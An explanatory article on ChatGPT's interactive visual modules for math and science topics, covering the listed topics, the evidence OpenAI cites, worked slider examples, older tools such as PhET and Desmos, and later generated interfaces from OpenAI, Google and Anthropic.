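# ChatGPT's interactive visual explanations for math and science

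## What did OpenAI add to ChatGPT in March 2026?

On 10 March 2026, OpenAI added interactive modules to the answers its chatbot, ChatGPT, gives on more than 70 topics in mathematics and science. These are figures or graphs inside the answer that recalculate when the user changes a value. For example, someone who asks about the Pythagorean theorem can get a written explanation and a right-angled triangle whose shorter sides they can stretch or shrink.

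A variable is a quantity in a formula that the user can change. In the formula for the area of a circle, A = πr², the radius r is a variable and π is a fixed number, so changing r changes the area A.

Users do not have to switch anything on. When someone asks about a covered topic, ChatGPT can add a module to its written explanation, according to OpenAI's announcement, *New ways to learn math and science in ChatGPT* (2026), though the post does not promise a module every time. It suggests three prompts to try: "Help me understand the Pythagorean Theorem", "How can I find the area of a circle?" and "Explain how PV=nRT works", which is about the ideal gas law, the relationship between the pressure, volume, amount and temperature of a gas.

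The controls are simple. TechRadar's *I tried ChatGPT’s new visual explanations for math* describes sliders and points that can be dragged around a grid, with the diagram and the calculated result changing as they move. OpenAI's post says users can "manipulate formulas" as well as variables, but does not explain which changes to a formula a module will accept.

OpenAI released the modules worldwide to all logged-in users, on free and paid plans. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) describe the availability slightly more narrowly, as "consumer and business plans". The entry does not mention ChatGPT Edu, the version for educational institutions, so it is unclear whether students on a campus plan had the modules at launch. Press coverage does not resolve this, because The Decoder's *ChatGPT now explains math and physics with interactive visualizations* and Kelly's *OpenAI Adds Interactive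 Math and Science Learning Tools to ChatGPT* both repeat the company's own description.

The release was one of several changes that added visual and interactive elements to ChatGPT's answers. In January 2026, according to the same release notes, OpenAI added small visuals for everyday questions such as unit conversions, and in February it let users preview diagrams and small apps inside a conversation. In October, it introduced Intelligent UI, which lets ChatGPT create interactive elements to suit a particular question.

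### The topics

OpenAI says the first set of topics is most relevant to high school and college-age learners. It names 25 of them in alphabetical order and covers the rest with "and others". The named topics are grouped by subject below.

| Subject | Topics that OpenAI names |
|---|---|
| Geometry | Pythagorean theorem; area of a triangle; area of a circle; equation of a circle; volume of a cylinder; volume and surface area of a cone; surface area of a sphere |
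| Algebra and trigonometry | linear equation; slope–intercept form; square of a binomial; difference of squares; angle sum identity |
| Physics and chemistry | Ohm's law; Coulomb's law; Hooke's law; kinetic energy; potential energy; lens equation; period–frequency relation; exponential decay; Charles' law; ideal gas law |
| Finance and statistics | compound interest; degrees of freedom |

Ohm's law relates voltage, current and resistance in a circuit. Coulomb's law gives the force between two electric charges, and Hooke's law gives the force needed to stretch a spring. Charles' law describes how a gas expands as it warms at constant pressure. The angle sum identity expresses the sine or cosine of the sum of two angles in terms of the sines and cosines of the individual angles.

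Two of the placements are judgment calls. Exponential decay is as much a topic in algebra as in physics, where it describes radioactive material, among other things. "Degrees of freedom" usually refers to the number of values in a statistical calculation that can vary, but the phrase also has a meaning in mechanics, and OpenAI does not say which it intends.

Nearly all of the named topics can be expressed as a short formula with a few quantities, which makes them well suited to sliders. Geometry and physics account for 18 of the 25, counting the gas laws as physics. None are from calculus or biology, although the 45 or more unnamed topics may include some. The list also has nothing that a student would mainly learn by writing a proof or running an experiment with real equipment.

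Users can also get visuals for topics that are not on the published list. TechRadar's reviewer got interactive visuals for the distance between two points on a graph and the odds in coin flips, neither of which is among the 25 listed. Both may be among those OpenAI did not name. OpenAI said in March that it planned to add more subjects over time, but gave no dates and did not say which would come first.

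### Study mode and quizzes

OpenAI presents the modules as an addition to two learning tools already in ChatGPT. The older and more ambitious one is study mode, released on 29 July 2025, which guides a student through a problem step by step instead of giving the answer at once. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT will now generate interactive visuals to help you with math*, study mode was a response to the large number of students using chatbots to complete their coursework.

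When a student turns on study mode, ChatGPT asks questions before it gives answers, such as what the student already knows, where they got stuck, or what step they would try next. It also offers hints, breaks large subjects into smaller parts, and checks understanding with quizzes and open-ended questions. Students can upload class notes, a worksheet, or a photo of a problem to work from.

Study mode began as a set of written instructions that the model receives along with the student's messages. OpenAI wrote them with teachers, scientists and specialists in teaching methods, according to *Introducing study mode* (2025). The instructions tell the model to encourage active participation, give useful feedback, manage cognitive load (the demand a task makes on working memory) and develop metacognition (students' awareness of their own thinking). OpenAI chose instructions over retraining the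 model because it could revise them quickly in response to students, and it accepted "some inconsistent behavior and mistakes across conversations" as a result.

Some of that inconsistency remains. OpenAI's current help page, *Using study mode in ChatGPT*, warns that study mode sometimes gives a direct answer anyway and advises students to ask for hints if that happens. Students can turn study mode off at any point in a chat, unless their school requires it. Parents can schedule hours when a linked teenager's new chats start in study mode.

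The 2025 post listed "clearer visualizations for complex or text-heavy concepts" among the improvements OpenAI was exploring, and the March 2026 modules fit that description. Unlike study mode, which holds back the answer so that the student does some of the reasoning, a module comes with an explanation, and the student can read it without using the sliders.

The other tool is quizzes, which the March post describes as a way to strengthen recall and prepare for exams. OpenAI has since developed them further, and from 14 August 2026 users can ask ChatGPT for a quiz on any topic and answer the questions in the conversation. OpenAI's *Issue 5* (2026), a newsletter for educators, says that students get feedback along the way, and it recommends the quizzes to teachers for retrieval practice, which means recalling something instead of rereading it. OpenAI added flashcards on 22 September.

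A student could use a module to see that doubling a circle's radius quadruples its area, then take a quiz a day later to check whether they still know it. OpenAI mentioned no test or score inside the modules in its March announcement, so taking a quiz is up to the student.

### Why OpenAI says it built the modules

The first reason is demand, as OpenAI says 140 million people use ChatGPT each week to help them understand math and science concepts. The company does not explain how it counted them. The figure also predates the modules and covers people who ask ChatGPT about these subjects in any way, so it doesn't measure how many have used a module or learned from one. It is still very large as a measure of the potential audience.

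The second reason is that many people find the material hard. According to OpenAI, more than half of American adults in a Gallup survey "said they struggle with math", and many parents said they did not feel confident helping their children learn it.

Gallup's own account is milder. For this question, Gallup asked people to choose three words from a list of ten to describe how doing math makes them feel, not whether they struggle with it. The most popular word was "challenged", chosen by 60%, Senseman reports in *Math Moves Americans, Mentally and Emotionally*. "Interested" came second, with 48%, and about a quarter chose "confused".

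The difference matters because people can enjoy a challenge. Gallup evidently saw the ambiguity, because it left "challenged" out when it sorted respondents by whether their feelings about math were positive or negative, according to its full report, *The Value of Math in Work and Life* (2025). It found that 47% had only positive feelings, 37% only negative ones and 16% a mixture. So the survey supports the claim that a large minority of Americans dislike or are confused by math, but not quite the claim that most of them struggle with it.

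The survey's results for young adults give OpenAI's case more support. Among adults aged 18 to 24, the group closest to the intended users, 32% had only positive feelings, compared with 61% of those aged 65 and over. The survey covered only adults, so it did not include high school students.

Among parents with only positive feelings about math, 73% were confident that they could help with their child's math homework, compared with 38% of those with only negative feelings. For parents of high schoolers, the figures fall to 60% and 18%, and most of the topics OpenAI named are high school topics.

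The survey looks sound. Gallup questioned 5,136 adults online between 2 and 6 December 2024, including 808 parents of children in school, all from its randomly recruited panel. The Gates Foundation paid for the work. Gallup puts the margin of error at 1.9 percentage points for all adults and 4.3 for parents. It must be wider for parents of high schoolers, who are a smaller group. A single survey cannot show whether disliking math makes parents less confident or the reverse.

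As its remaining reason, OpenAI says research suggests that visual, interactive learning can give many students a stronger conceptual understanding than traditional instruction. Conceptual understanding means knowing why a relationship holds and how its parts connect, as opposed to recalling a formula. A student can recite PV = nRT without knowing what happens to the pressure when the gas in a sealed container gets hotter. OpenAI hopes that moving the temperature slider and watching the pressure climb will fix the relationship in the student's mind.

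### What early testers said

Before the launch, OpenAI showed the modules to some of their intended users. High school- and college-age students told OpenAI they better understood how the variables in a formula depend on each other. Parents found the modules a livelier way to go over problems with their children. Educators thought such tools could get students to see how a concept works instead of just memorizing the formula.

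Anjini Grover, a high school mathematics teacher and the only teacher named in the post, praised "how strongly this feature emphasizes conceptual understanding." She liked that it goes beyond the original question and prompts the student to explore connections.

These comments are encouraging, but they are weak evidence of learning. The post doesn't include the number of participants, a comparison group or test scores, and OpenAI chose which comments to publish. The students reported feeling that they understood, but a student can find an explanation clear and still fail the next problem. The educators were predicting what the tools could do.

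A proper test would compare students who used the modules with students who learned the same material without them. If students chose their own group, the more motivated ones might all pick the new tool and then score higher for reasons unrelated to it. Researchers avoid this problem with a randomized trial, which the University of Florida's *Glossary of terms* (2024) defines as an experiment that assigns eligible participants at random to an intervention group or a comparison group. Random assignment spreads the motivated students across both groups, so researchers can attribute a later difference in scores to the tool if it is too large to be luck.

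The size of that difference needs a common scale, because one study may use a 20-point quiz and another a national exam. The usual choice is the effect size. In the form that Kraft (2020) sets out, it is the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores are spread:

effect size = (average of group 1 − average of group 2) ÷ standard deviation

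Suppose students with the modules average 75 on a test, students without them average 70, and the standard deviation is 10. The 5-point difference is half a standard deviation, so the effect size is 0.5. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average student with the modules did better than about 69% of the students without them. An effect size of zero means no difference, according to the University of Oregon's *Effect Sizes*, and a negative one means the students with the modules did worse.

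A single trial can give a misleading result because of chance or an unusual school, so researchers also carry out meta-analyses, which pool the effect sizes of many earlier studies into an overall estimate, usually giving more weight to the more precise studies. The estimate is limited by what those studies measured. If most of them tested students an hour after the lesson, researchers can learn little from it about what those students remember months later.

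## What can a learner discover by changing a variable?

A learner who changes a variable in a module can see how a formula's result changes over a range of numbers, whereas a solved problem shows the result for only one set. The learner can see whether the result rises or falls, and whether it does so steadily or suddenly.

### One exchange from start to finish

Suppose a student asks ChatGPT for help understanding the Pythagorean theorem. ChatGPT replies with a written explanation and a triangle with sliders. When the student lengthens one of the shorter sides, the software uses the formula to recalculate the longest side and redraws the triangle. The student notices that the longest side grew by less than the side they changed, and asks why. After ChatGPT answers, the student can use the sliders to check the answer against the figure.

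OpenAI's announcement says that users "instantly see how those changes affect graphs and outcomes", but the company has not explained what carries out the recalculation. Ordinary program code probably does it, without a new reply from the language model each time a slider moves. This inference is fairly safe because TechRadar's reviewer found that the diagram reacted immediately, whereas a language model usually needs at least a moment to write a reply, and the arithmetic is easy for ordinary code.

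It is unclear whether ChatGPT receives the slider positions when the student asks a follow-up question. If it doesn't, "Why did it grow so little?" could get an answer that is vague or about the wrong triangle. The student can avoid this by including the numbers, as in "With sides of 6 and 4, why is the longest side 7.21 and not 10?"

The module also may not show the steps of a calculation. Ekpotu (2026) wrote in *Struggling With Math?* that the new responses walk through solutions step by step, but OpenAI's announcement uses that phrase only for study mode. If a triangle diagram jumps from one result to the next, the student doesn't see the squaring, the adding and the square root. A student who wants those steps can look for them in the written explanation or ask ChatGPT.

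### What a reviewer saw

Most launch coverage describes the modules in general terms. Digital Watch's *ChatGPT dynamic visual explanations introduce interactive learning tools*, for example, mentions that a user can adjust a triangle's sides and see the longest side update instantly. TechRadar's review is more useful because Eric Hal Schwartz tried three topics and described what happened on screen.

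For the Pythagorean theorem, Schwartz got a right-angled triangle beside the explanation, with sliders for the two shorter sides. The longest side adjusted automatically. A square drawn on each side grew and shrank with the triangle. He wrote that watching the squares made the relationship "suddenly obvious".

He also asked about independent events, using two coin flips as the example. The control changed the probability of each event, and a chart showed where the two overlapped. With fair coins, the chart's four squares were equal. Each square presumably represented one combination of heads and tails, with a probability of ½ × ½, or 25%.

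The chart would show independence more clearly with an unfair coin, because two fair coins make all four squares the same size. If the first coin landed on heads 80% of the time and the second stayed fair, the probabilities would be 40% for two heads, 40% for heads then tails, 10% for tails then heads and 10% for two tails. The events are independent because the second coin is equally likely to land on heads or tails whichever way the first one lands.

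The review is good evidence of what the modules do, but much weaker evidence of whether people learn from them. Schwartz called the theorem "a dependable classic", so he had probably seen it before, and he did not test himself afterwards. He also didn't report asking a follow-up question.

The four examples below use numbers chosen for illustration. The actual module for each topic may have different starting values and controls.

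### Pythagorean theorem: doubling one side

The theorem relates the three sides of a right-angled triangle:

a² + b² = c²

Here a and b are the lengths of the two shorter sides, and c is the length of the hypotenuse, the side opposite the right angle. If a is 3 and b is 4, then c² = 9 + 16 = 25, so c is 5.

If the student doubles a from 3 to 6 and leaves b at 4, c² becomes 36 + 16 = 52, so c rises from 5 to only about 7.21. Doubling both of the shorter sides, to 6 and 8, would double c to 10.

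The squares in Schwartz's figure help explain this. Doubling a makes its square four times as large, from 9 to 36, while the square on b stays at 16. The square on c has to equal the sum of the other two, so its area roughly doubles, from 25 to 52. For c to double, its square would have to reach 100.

A learner who moves the slider through its whole range can also see that the same increase in a adds more to the hypotenuse when a is already long. With b fixed at 4, lengthening a from 0 to 1 adds only 0.12 to the hypotenuse, taking it from 4 to 4.12. Lengthening a from 11 to 12 adds 0.94, nearly as much as the change in a.

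The reason is visible in the shape of the triangle. When a is short, the hypotenuse runs almost parallel to b, so lengthening a mostly tilts the hypotenuse. As a becomes much longer than b, the hypotenuse becomes almost parallel to a, and any increase in a lengthens it by nearly the same amount. A student who solves only the 3-4-5 triangle can get the right answer without learning how this effect changes.

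### Ohm's law: a line and a curve

Ohm's law describes how much electric current flows through part of a circuit:

I = V ÷ R

In Ohm's law, I is the current in amperes, V is the voltage in volts, and R is the resistance in ohms. Voltage is the electrical push that drives the current, and resistance is how strongly the component opposes it. Engadget's report on the launch included an image of ChatGPT explaining this law.

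With 12 volts across 4 ohms, the current is 3 amperes. Doubling the resistance to 8 ohms halves the current to 1.5 amperes. From those two results, a student might wrongly conclude that every extra 4 ohms removes 1.5 amperes, so 12 ohms would stop the current completely.

At 12 volts, a resistance of 12 ohms gives a current of 1 ampere, and 16 ohms gives 0.75 amperes. Each extra 4 ohms reduces the current by less than the last, so a graph of current against resistance is a curve that flattens out without reaching zero.

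The current rises steeply as the resistance gets close to zero. At 2 ohms the current is 6 amperes, at 1 ohm it is 12, and at half an ohm it is 24. This is why a short circuit, a path with almost no resistance, can be dangerous. A real battery cannot supply unlimited current, but it may supply enough to overheat a wire.

The voltage control works differently. With the resistance fixed at 4 ohms, 12 volts gives 3 amperes, 24 volts gives 6 and 36 volts gives 9. Every extra 12 volts adds 3 amperes, so the graph is a straight line. The student can see from the two graphs that multiplying and dividing have very different effects, which the single calculation 12 ÷ 4 = 3 doesn't show.

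### Lens equation: where the image jumps

A converging lens, such as a magnifying glass, bends light rays toward each other. The lens equation gives the position of the image it forms:

1/f = 1/u + 1/v

The focal length, f, is the distance from the lens to the point where the lens brings parallel rays together. The object is a distance u from the lens, and the image is a distance v from it. By the usual convention, v is positive when the image is on the opposite side of the lens from the object.

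If an object is 30 cm from a lens with a focal length of 10 cm, the image distance v is given by 1/v = 1/10 − 1/30 = 1/15, so the image forms 15 cm beyond the lens. The table shows what happens as the object moves closer. Dividing the image distance by the object distance gives the size of the image relative to the object.

| Object distance | Image distance | What the image is like |
|---|---|---|
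| 30 cm | 15 cm | Upside down, half the object's size |
| 20 cm | 20 cm | Upside down, the same size |
| 12 cm | 60 cm | Upside down, five times the size |
| 10 cm | No finite value | No image at any finite distance |
| 5 cm | −10 cm | Virtual, upright, twice the size |

The image moves slowly at first. Bringing the object closer, from 30 cm to 20 cm, pushes the image back only 5 cm. Going from 20 cm to 12 cm pushes it back another 40 cm, and one more centimeter, to 11 cm, pushes it back another 50 cm, to 110 cm.

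At 10 cm, the object's distance from the lens equals the focal length. Light from each point on the object leaves the lens as parallel rays, which never meet, so there is no finite image distance.

When the object is closer than that, the rays spread apart after passing through the lens. To someone looking through it, they seem to come from a larger object behind the lens. This is a virtual image, and it is what a person sees through a magnifying glass held close to a page. The minus sign in the table means that the image is on the same side of the lens as the object. A sheet of paper placed there would not show an image, because the rays do not meet there.

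On a graph, the image distance rises off the top as the object approaches 10 cm, then reappears from the bottom once the object passes that point. If a slider moved in whole centimeters and the student went quickly from 11 to 9, the image distance would jump from 110 to −90 cm. The jump marks a real change in what the light does, though it could look like a software fault. Solving the equation only for an object at 30 cm would not reveal this change.

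By moving the slider toward its far end, a learner can also discover that beyond a certain distance, moving the object hardly changes where the image forms. An object 1 meter away forms an image 11.1 cm from the lens, and an object 10 meters away forms one at 10.1 cm. For the same reason, a camera focused on a distant hill also shows the hill behind it sharply.

### Compound interest: the second decade

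Compound interest is interest paid on earlier interest as well as on the original sum. If the bank adds interest once a year, the formula is:

A = P(1 + r)ᵗ

P is the starting amount, r is the annual interest rate as a decimal, t is the number of years and A is the final amount. At 5%, r is 0.05, so each year multiplies the balance by 1.05.

$1,000 grows to about $1,629 after 10 years and about $2,653 after 20. The account earns $629 in the first decade and $1,024 in the second, although the saver adds nothing and the rate doesn't change. The yearly interest rises from $50 in the first year to $126 in the twentieth.

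Simple interest, which the bank pays only on the original $1,000, would add $50 every year, for a total of $1,500 after 10 years and $2,000 after 20. Compounding therefore earns $129 more after 10 years, $653 more after 20, and $1,822 more after 30. A student who solves one ten-year problem sees the formula before compounding has made much difference.

Doubling the starting amount doubles the final amount, whatever the rate and the number of years. Doubling the rate to 10% more than doubles the interest. The interest earned over 10 years rises from $629 to $1,594, about two and a half times as much, and the interest earned over 20 years rises from $1,653 to $5,727, about three and a half times as much.

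A module might use a formula in which the bank adds interest more than once a year. With monthly additions, the same 5% rate turns $1,000 into about $1,647 after 10 years, so a small mismatch with a textbook answer does not necessarily mean either is wrong.

### Changing one variable at a time

A student who moves two controls together cannot tell which one caused a change, or whether one hid the effect of the other. In the circuit above, doubling both the voltage and the resistance gives 24 ÷ 8 = 3 amperes, the same as before. A student who tried only that might decide that neither quantity matters. Changing each one separately shows that both affect the current and that their effects cancelled out.

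In his test of the distance between two points on a grid, Schwartz reported that the distance increased rapidly when he slid one point diagonally and more slowly when he moved it horizontally or vertically. A learner could easily conclude from this that diagonal moves have the biggest effect.

An example shows why that is not a general rule. If one point is at the corner of the grid and the other is 3 squares to the right and 4 squares up, the distance between them is 5, as in the 3-4-5 triangle. Moving the second point one square right increases the distance to 5.66, and moving it one square up instead increases it to 5.83. Doing both increases the distance to 6.40, which fits what Schwartz saw. But if the second point moves one square right and one square down, it ends up 4 across and 3 up, and the distance is still 5.

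A diagonal move changes two variables at once, the horizontal and vertical gaps. Depending on its direction, either both gaps grow or one grows while the other shrinks. A diagonal step is also longer than a step along one axis, which exaggerates the difference. A student who tries each direction separately can work this out and then predict what a diagonal move will do.

What a learner discovers also depends on which quantity the module recalculates. Engadget reported that users can change any variable, but in the triangle that Schwartz tried, the sliders controlled the two shorter sides and the module calculated the longest. In Ohm's law, if the voltage stays at 12 volts, raising the resistance from 4 to 8 ohms halves the current. If the current stays at 3 amperes, the same change doubles the voltage to 24 volts. Both results follow from the formula, but they describe different circuits.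 A battery keeps its voltage roughly constant, so the first result is closer to what happens when someone adds a resistor to a simple battery circuit.

The ideal gas law can be even more confusing, because pressure, volume, amount and temperature can all vary. Heating the gas raises its pressure if the container is rigid, but raises its volume if the gas is free to expand at constant pressure. Before drawing a conclusion from a slider, a student should check which other variables changed.

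Changing only one variable at a time can miss how its effect depends on the value of another. For example, $1,000 earning 5% compound interest grows to $1,629 in 10 years. Extending the time to 20 years adds $1,024, while keeping it at 10 years and raising the rate to 10% adds $965. Making both changes together adds $5,099, more than the $1,989 total of the separate increases, because the higher rate has twice as long to compound.

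A careful student would change each of two variables separately, returning to the starting values each time, and then change both together. If the combined effect differs from the sum of the separate effects, the variables interact. OpenAI's announcement doesn't suggest this routine, and a student who moves the sliders at random could easily miss the interaction.

### Predicting before moving the control

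A student can move a slider and watch what changes, or first write down what they expect to happen and why.

When a student drags the first side of a right triangle with sides 3 and 4 to 6, the hypotenuse becomes 7.21. The result looks plausible, so the student moves on. If asked to predict it beforehand, the student might have said 10, but without that question the student keeps the mistaken idea. A student who had written down 10 would have to explain the difference of 2.79, which would lead them to the squares on the sides.

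Each example can mislead a learner in a similar way. The predictions below are plausible wrong answers chosen as illustrations, not errors recorded in a study.

| Change | Tempting prediction | Result from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| One side of the triangle goes from 3 to 6; the other stays at 4 | Hypotenuse doubles to 10 | 7.21 |
| Resistance goes from 8 to 12 ohms at 12 volts | Current falls by another 1.5 amperes, to 0 | 1 ampere |
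| Object moves from 20 cm to 12 cm from the lens | Image moves back at the same rate as before, to 24 cm | 60 cm |
| Savings at 5% go from 10 years to 20 | Another $629 of interest, making $2,258 | $2,653 |

In the last three rows, the student has seen one change and assumed that the quantity will keep changing at the same rate. This is a sensible first guess, and it works for the voltage slider. Someone who only watches may never notice that they made this assumption.

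Predicting a direction or a limit may be more revealing than predicting an exact number, because anyone who knows the formula can get 7.21 from a calculator without thinking about triangles. For instance, a student could reason that making one side 3 units longer cannot add more than 3 units to the hypotenuse, so the answer must be between 5 and 8, which rules out 10 before any calculation.

A wrong prediction is most useful when the student follows it with another. After working out why the answer was 7.21, the student could predict the hypotenuse for sides of 12 and 4, then move the slider to see the answer, 12.65. A correct prediction, with a reason, is better evidence of understanding than a feeling that the figure made sense.

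The student also has to make the prediction before moving the slider. Dragging slowly from 3 to 6 shows the values in between, so by the time the side reaches 5, the student can guess the rest from the trend.

Neither OpenAI's announcement nor TechRadar's review mentions a module that asks for a prediction. Schwartz describes moving the controls and watching the result, which is probably how most people would use them. But a student can ask ChatGPT to have them predict each result before moving a slider. Study mode, where ChatGPT already asks students what step they would try next, seems a natural place for this, although the announcement does not say whether the modules appear there.

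## How do prepared modules differ from interfaces that an AI generates?

Developers design a prepared module in advance for one topic, so they can test it before any student uses it. An AI model generates an interface to answer one question, so the student who asked is usually the first person to see it.

### Tools that predate chatbots

Teachers were using interactive figures in math and science lessons long before ChatGPT had any. Three of the best-known tools are PhET, GeoGebra and Desmos. They differ in how much the makers leave for a teacher or student to decide.

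PhET leaves the least to be decided during use, because each of its simulations comes with its own pictures and controls. The physicist Carl Wieman founded the project at the University of Colorado Boulder in 2002. Its name stood for Physics Education Technology, but it now also covers chemistry, biology, earth science and math, with well over 100 free simulations in all.

The simulation of Ohm's law has sliders for voltage and resistance. As the student moves them, the current changes and the letters in V = IR grow or shrink to match their values. The voltage runs from 0.1 to 9 volts and the resistance from 10 to 1,000 ohms, so the current cannot exceed 0.9 amperes. These limits prevent division by zero and rule out a short circuit.

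PhET's designers start with what they want students to learn and build a draft simulation. They then watch students, one at a time, think aloud as they use it. If students misread a picture or overlook a control, the designers change it and test again. To keep written instructions to a minimum, they use the simulation's starting values, limits and layout to steer students toward useful experiments. PhET's researchers call this "implicit scaffolding", using a teaching term for temporary support.

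PhET's gas simulation shows the benefit of this kind of planning. In PV = nRT, the effect of heating depends on which other quantities can change, so the simulation has a "hold constant" control that lets the student choose which quantity stays fixed. If the student fixes the pressure and lets the volume vary, heating moves the container wall outward.

A teacher can try a PhET simulation before a lesson and expect the class to get the same one. PhET's website also has activities written by other teachers. The ordinary version doesn't report what each student did. PhET licenses another version, PhET-iO, that lets publishers and other organizations hide controls, change the starting values and collect data on students' actions.

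GeoGebra is more like a construction kit. Markus Hohenwarter began it in 2001 as a student project at the University of Salzburg. A user can draw a triangle, drag one corner and see every dependent length, angle and equation update. Users have published a huge number of activities built this way. A teacher can copy one, edit it, hide tools that students don't need, and watch the class work on it live.

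Most GeoGebra activities have not been tested through anything like PhET's student interviews. GeoGebra's software handles the geometry, but the author of an activity supplies the formulas and decides what to show. If a teacher types the volume of a cone as ½πr²h instead of ⅓πr²h, GeoGebra will accurately plot the wrong formula. A generated interface has the same weakness, except that its author is an AI model.

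Desmos, which Eli Luberoff founded in 2011, is best known for a free graphing calculator. When someone types y = mx + b, the calculator offers to add sliders for m and b. The company also made classroom activities. In 2022, the curriculum publisher Amplify took over the activities, while a separate company, Desmos Studio, kept the calculators. During an activity, a teacher can limit the class to certain screens, pause everyone, hide students' names and see their answers as they come in.

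Some Desmos activities require students to make a prediction, a step that a slider lets them skip. In *Function Carnival*, students watch a man being fired from a cannon and draw a graph of his height over time. The animation then plays back their graph beside the real flight. If a student's curve doubles back and gives two heights for the same moment, two men appear in the air. The student can see that something is wrong without a teacher marking the graph, because the designers planned for that mistake.

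### Where the March modules fit

OpenAI's March modules are closest to PhET, since they cover a fixed list of topics and a student can use them without building anything. The fixed list suggests that OpenAI designed or at least approved each module in advance. However, the company has said little about how it made them. It described early testers' reactions, but no process for checking the formulas, choosing the sliders' limits or finding out whether students misread a figure.

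The modules have a clear advantage over PhET because they appear beside an explanation when a student asks a question. The student can then ask follow-up questions that a PhET simulation can't answer, such as why the current fell. Students also have to know about PhET to use it, but they may get a module just by asking ChatGPT about Ohm's law.

Teachers get much less control. OpenAI's release notes mention no way to set a module's starting values, hide a control or see what a class did with it. A teacher can give everyone the same prompt, but some students may not get a module.

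### How Intelligent UI builds an interface

Intelligent UI is OpenAI's name for the generated interfaces that arrived in ChatGPT with its GPT-6 models. OpenAI began releasing it to Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise users on 7 October 2026, and to free users and those on Go, a cheaper paid plan, the next day.

*With GPT-6, ChatGPT's responses are much more visually appealing and interactive* (Wheatley, 2026) describes two examples from OpenAI's press briefing. Someone who asked how to put together a seven-speed bicycle got pictures of the main parts, with a button to learn more about each. Someone planning a lamb roast got pictures of the dishes and a recipe that adjusted the ingredient amounts when they changed the number of guests.

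OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 and Intelligent UI for everyone* (2026), explains that the model works from a library of ready components, so it doesn't have to invent a new button or chart each time. It chooses components that suit the question, arranges them and fills in their contents. For the lamb roast, it would choose a control for the number of guests, list the ingredients and specify how each amount depends on that number.

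A compiler, which is a program that translates instructions into a form a computer can run, then turns what the model has written into a working interface. A compiler usually needs the complete instructions before the result is usable, but OpenAI's can show parts of the interface while the model is still writing the rest. OpenAI had already been showing generated interactive content on the web progressively since 21 August.

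OpenAI also trained the model to judge when interactivity helps and when text is enough. For example, someone who asks for the boiling point of water needs a number, not a temperature slider. According to Wheatley, ChatGPT will reformat a plain-text answer to be more interactive if the user asks.

In the lamb recipe, deciding which numbers the guest control should change needs the most care. If 2 kg of meat feeds six people, nine people need 3 kg, and ordinary program code can calculate that reliably. But two joints side by side don't need to cook for twice as long as one. If the model applied the guest control to every number in the recipe, the lamb would be badly overcooked even though the arithmetic was correct.

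### A student and a wing

OpenAI's post gives the example of a student exploring how a wing produces lift, the upward force that keeps an aircraft in the air. Lift isn't among the 25 topics that OpenAI named in March, but an AI can generate an interface for it on request, so the student doesn't have to wait for someone to prepare a module.

It is also a harder topic than most of those 25. Engineers usually calculate lift with this formula:

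L = ½ρv²SC

Here L is the lift in newtons, ρ is the air density, v is the air's speed relative to the wing and S is the wing area. C is the lift coefficient, a number that depends on the wing's shape and its angle to the oncoming air. The values below are illustrative, and OpenAI's example may use different controls.

At sea level, air has a density of about 1.225 kilograms per cubic meter. A wing of 16 square meters with a lift coefficient of 0.5, moving at 50 meters per second, produces 12,250 newtons of lift, enough to hold up about 1,250 kilograms. At half the speed, the lift falls to a quarter, about 3,060 newtons. A speed slider would show this well, and the model could build one from the formula alone.

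A slider for the wing's angle is harder to make because the formula doesn't include how C changes with the angle. At small angles, tilting the front of the wing up increases lift fairly steadily. On many wings, the air stops following the upper surface at around 15 degrees, and lift falls. This is called a stall, and it can make an aircraft drop suddenly.

Suppose the model used the steady increase for every angle. The slider would move smoothly, the graph would be a straight line, and the student would conclude that a steeper wing always gives more lift. The library of components couldn't prevent this, because the slider and graph would both be working as intended. An aeronautical engineer who tried the interface first would probably notice the error as soon as they moved the slider past 20 degrees.

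The interface may also depend on the student's plan. OpenAI uses GPT-6 Sol for Intelligent UI on the plans that got it first and GPT-6 Luna on Free and Go, so two classmates who ask the same question could get interfaces from different models. Pro users who choose the most intensive reasoning option get GPT-6 Astra, which doesn't support Intelligent UI. A prepared module doesn't vary this way unless OpenAI makes several versions.

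### What happened to the March modules?

It is unclear whether the original modules remain in ChatGPT. OpenAI's release notes from the launch on 10 March to 30 October don't mention new topics for the modules, their removal or their merger into Intelligent UI, and the entry for Intelligent UI doesn't mention the modules.

OpenAI probably didn't remove the prepared modules without replacing them. In the same period, it used the notes to announce the retirement of its Atlas browser, the daily updates called Pulse and several older models, so it would be a little odd to drop a feature for more than 70 school topics without mentioning it. An unannounced replacement seems more plausible, since a student who got a generated triangle instead of a prepared one might not notice. OpenAI may also have added topics without considering them important enough for an entry.

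The features OpenAI announced after March gave the model a larger part in making the visuals. In June, ChatGPT began adding interactive bar, line, pie and scatter charts to some answers. These charts are partly prepared because the model fills standard chart types with whatever data suits the question. In August, OpenAI announced plugins for students and educators, which are add-ons that can create interactive explanations from a student's own course materials or interactive visuals for a teacher's lesson. Intelligent UI then extended generation to ordinary questions in chat.

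A student who asks about the Pythagorean theorem now may see either a prepared triangle or one the model generated, and there is no mention in the notes of a label that distinguishes them. One rough test is to ask the same question in two new chats. If the controls, colors or layout differ, the model probably generated at least one of the figures. If they are identical, a prepared module is more likely, although a model could produce the same figure twice.

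### What Gemini and Claude offer

Google released a generative interface before OpenAI did, with its Gemini 3 model in November 2025. Wheatley finds OpenAI's version, Intelligent UI, more colorful and heavier on graphics. Google began with two formats in its Gemini app. One arranges an answer like a magazine page, with pictures and parts to tap. In the other, Gemini writes the code for an interactive page to suit the question.

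*Generative UI*, a 2025 paper by Google researchers, also compared generated pages with pages made by people. Human judges strongly preferred the generated pages to ordinary chatbot text when they ignored how long the pages took to create. They preferred pages by human experts overall, but rated the generated ones at least comparable in about half of cases. These ratings are better evidence of good presentation than of accuracy, because people can prefer an attractive page without noticing that a formula in it is wrong.

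Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, also builds visuals inside its answers. The company's *Claude now creates interactive charts, diagrams and visualizations* gives two examples that would suit a classroom: an adjustable compound interest curve and a periodic table that users can click for details. The feature is on by default. Claude decides when a visual would help, and users can also request one, for example by typing "draw this as a diagram".

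Claude makes these visuals with HTML, the code behind web pages, according to Anthropic's *Custom visuals in chat and Cowork*. This probably gives it more freedom than a set of ready components would, because it can try to write an unusual diagram for a chemistry student from scratch. But the controls are newly written too, so a slider could fail or a label could cover part of the graph. OpenAI can test each component once and reuse it, which should make those faults rarer, though neither approach ensures that the science is right.

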